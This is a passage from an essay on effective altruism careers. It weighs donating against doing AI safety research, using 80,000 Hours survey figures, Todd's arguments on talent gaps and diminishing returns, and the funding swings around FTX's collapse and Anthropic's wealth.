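80,000 Hours had tried to measure something close to Nanda's missing term. In its *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), staff at effective altruist organisations said how much money they would need to receive to make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years, assuming the hire would not work for anyone else in that time.

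| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior hire, median | $1 million | $3 million |
| Senior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $500,000 to $19 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $30,000 to $1 million | $60,000 to $3.2 million |

Over three years the engineer would give $660,000. By the 2018 medians, an organisation would prefer her money to a typical junior employee, but would much prefer a typical senior employee to her money. The answers vary so widely that some employers would choose the other way in both cases.

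The 2018 survey also asked what Open Philanthropy should pay to gain one more person who could get a job in technical AI safety at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million. Respondents also said how much larger a later donation would have to be to match one made today, and the median answer implied a discount of 16 per cent a year. At that rate, $220,000 a year for the rest of the engineer's career is worth about $1.6 million today. The typical respondent would therefore have preferred that she do safety research rather than donate, if she was good enough for one of those jobs.

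Answers to other questions supported the same conclusion. On a scale from 0 to 4, organisations in 2018 rated the shortage of talent at 2.8 and the shortage of funding at 1.5. In 2017 they estimated that they could do 28 per cent more good if their funding doubled, and 49 per cent more if their pool of applicants, adjusted for quality, doubled. If the good they did followed the kind of curve used earlier for grants, the 28 per cent estimate would imply an exponent of 0.36, which means the last dollar would do about a third as much good as the average one.

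But employers' answers to the main question can't be used directly in the engineer's rule. An organisation that loses someone can hire a replacement, so the figure it gives should already exclude the value of the replacement's work. Having to recruit and train the replacement also raises the figure. 80,000 Hours points out that a newcomer still has to be hired and trained, so she is worth less than an equally good person who already has the job.

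Easy fundraising also raises the figure. An organisation that can raise money whenever it likes has little use for another million, so it will demand an enormous sum for losing even an ordinary employee. That sum reflects how little the organisation needs money more than its need for staff, and a donor can give to someone else. Most respondents seem to have thought for only a couple of minutes, and they had a motive to overrate their own staff. 80,000 Hours thought mistakes had probably pushed the figures up, and recommended against relying on them for career decisions.

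It drafted a better question, in which a genie offers an employer a choice. The genie will either create a new applicant, who beats the next-best one by as much as the last hire seemed to at the time, or give a sum of money to whichever organisations the employer names. In this version, the new applicant goes through the same hiring process as anyone else and the money can go where it would do most good, but the employer still has to guess.

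### The trouble with "talent gaps"

80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) helped make "talent gap" a common phrase among effective altruists. Soon after the 2018 survey, Todd warned in 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* that the phrase was misleading people. Fields are usually short of people with particular skills rather than talented people in general. Work on AI, for example, was short of machine-learning researchers who could set the direction of a new field and understood the alignment problem.

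A gap of that kind may be evidence that most people can't help to fill it, since employers would otherwise have filled it already. A typical hiring process accepts between 1 and 10 per cent of applicants. An organisation that accepts three times its usual share will still turn away at least 70 per cent. A very able engineer who reads that alignment needs talent, applies and is rejected may conclude that she has no talent, when she only lacks one unusual combination of skills.

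Employers can't always close the gap by offering more money. If an organisation with ten equally paid staff raises all their salaries by 10 per cent to attract one more person, the raises cost as much as another salary, so the new person in effect costs twice as much as the others. Todd thought employers should still seriously consider higher pay for posts they can't fill. He also noted that an organisation can be short of both money and people, or of neither if it mainly lacks managers or ideas instead. In that last case, the engineer's money and labour may both add little.

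### Small donors beside large foundations

Replaceability reduces the value of a donation if another funder would have paid for the same thing, although one participant in *Focusing on donations vs. impact through direct work* argued that it reduces the value of direct work but not of donations. Around 2021, effective altruists debated whether small donations still mattered when a few people had promised billions. A sceptic asked why a donor with less time and knowledge than Open Philanthropy should think a project is good if Open Philanthropy doesn't fund it, and why the project needs the donor's money if it does.

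Todd answered that a large foundation funds whatever does more good per dollar than some minimum, so any of its money that a small donor frees will do about that minimum amount of good per dollar. In his made-up example, the first $1 billion spent on a problem does 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion does 100, and the $100 billion after that does 10. Donors with $10 billion in total do an average of 190 units per dollar. A newcomer who adds $1 million does 100 per dollar, well below that average but ten times what the final $100 billion will do.

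In the engineer's rule, this means counting what the foundation funds with the freed money instead of the two researchers she pays. If the foundation would have funded both of them, and its next projects are half as good, her donation adds 1. A job in which her work is worth 3 and her replacement's would be worth 2 also adds 1, so she should be indifferent between the job and donating. If the foundation has plenty of money but too few staff to spend it, the freed $220,000 may sit in an account, and her donation adds almost nothing for now.

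A small donor does better by funding work that large foundations can't or won't fund. Handling a $500 application takes a foundation more time than the grant is worth. According to a commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, Open Philanthropy's median grant for AI safety in 2022 was $239,000, while that of the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individuals, was $19,000. The engineer's yearly donation could have paid for eleven of the smaller grants, though most of those would not have covered a full salary. The commenter thought individuals and small projects were more short of money than established organisations.

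Some large funders also avoid providing more than half of an organisation's income, so that it doesn't come to depend on them. If this limit is the only thing stopping a funder from giving more, a $220,000 donation from someone else lets the funder give another $220,000.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has estimated that the projects it recommends to other donors typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as the last dollar that Good Ventures, its main funder, spends on AI safety. If that applied to the engineer's two researchers, donating would add between 4 and 10, and she should donate even when her own work is worth 5 and her replacement's 2. But part of the advantage comes from political and other work that Good Ventures can't or doesn't support. Large funders already pay for ordinary research, so a donor who wants to fund only research should expect a smaller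 advantage.

### How quickly the shortage changes

Employers answered the surveys in 2017 and 2018, when money had recently become easier to get. Todd estimated that by about 2021 donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruist causes and were spending roughly 1 per cent of it a year. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX then became another large source of money. Its charitable fund gave grants readily, and people left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations.

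FTX collapsed in November 2022. Some grants it had promised never arrived, and some recipients were afraid to spend what they had in case creditors reclaimed it. Commenters on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* thought the collapse explained the shortage that Wentworth reported in mid-2023. FTX's money had drawn many new people into the field, who were all now applying to the remaining funders. Open Philanthropy had raised its standard for grants, as funders do when money is short.

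A shortage of money changes both the value of a donation and what is worth funding. Wentworth pointed out that grants to recruit and train newcomers made much less sense once funders couldn't afford the people already trained. He thought earning to give might be useful again, but that anyone who built a career on it would be betting that the shortage would last.

Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. A staff member said that the good done per dollar had stayed about the same, and that the 2024 total was smaller because the organization had too few people to assess grants. If he is right, returns hardly diminished over that range, although he was judging his own team's work.

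By late 2025, people in the field expected far more money. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* compared the mood to that of the months before FTX collapsed, because employees of AI companies were becoming rich and many intended to give. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, that came to about $38 billion, roughly 38 times what Coefficient Giving expected to distribute for AI work in 2026. In spring 2026, some expected Anthropic to go public as early as October, which would let the founders and staff sell their shares.

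In Todd's made-up figures, a second $10 billion would lower the good done by the next dollar from 100 units to 10. This would affect the engineer's choice only if the field couldn't find people to hire with the new money. Her $220,000 would then do much less good, while her research would be as valuable as before, so she should lean towards direct work. If the field could find people, it would grow, and her research would lose value along with her donations.

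New donors may also leave some work underfunded. Some people in AI safety expect money from Anthropic's shareholders to go mainly to technical research that Anthropic favours, and much less to campaigns for strict regulation or to researchers who think the company's approach is mistaken. A small donor who wants to fund either of these could do more good with her money than she could have when the field had less funding.

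None of the money is certain. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and an Anthropic employee warned that a company can prepare to sell shares and then not sell them. One commenter who remembered 2022 guessed that hundreds of people might have made sacrifices to change careers because of FTX's money, then had to compete for grants after it was gone.

Todd noticed that some jobs that had been hard to fill a couple of years earlier were attracting more good applicants than employers could tell apart. Someone who trains for research is preparing for the next 5 to 20 years, during which money and people may each become scarce several times. An engineer who leaves for research and can't return to her old salary is therefore taking a risk even if she has judged her own ability correctly. If her employer will give her a year's leave, she can try research without that risk.
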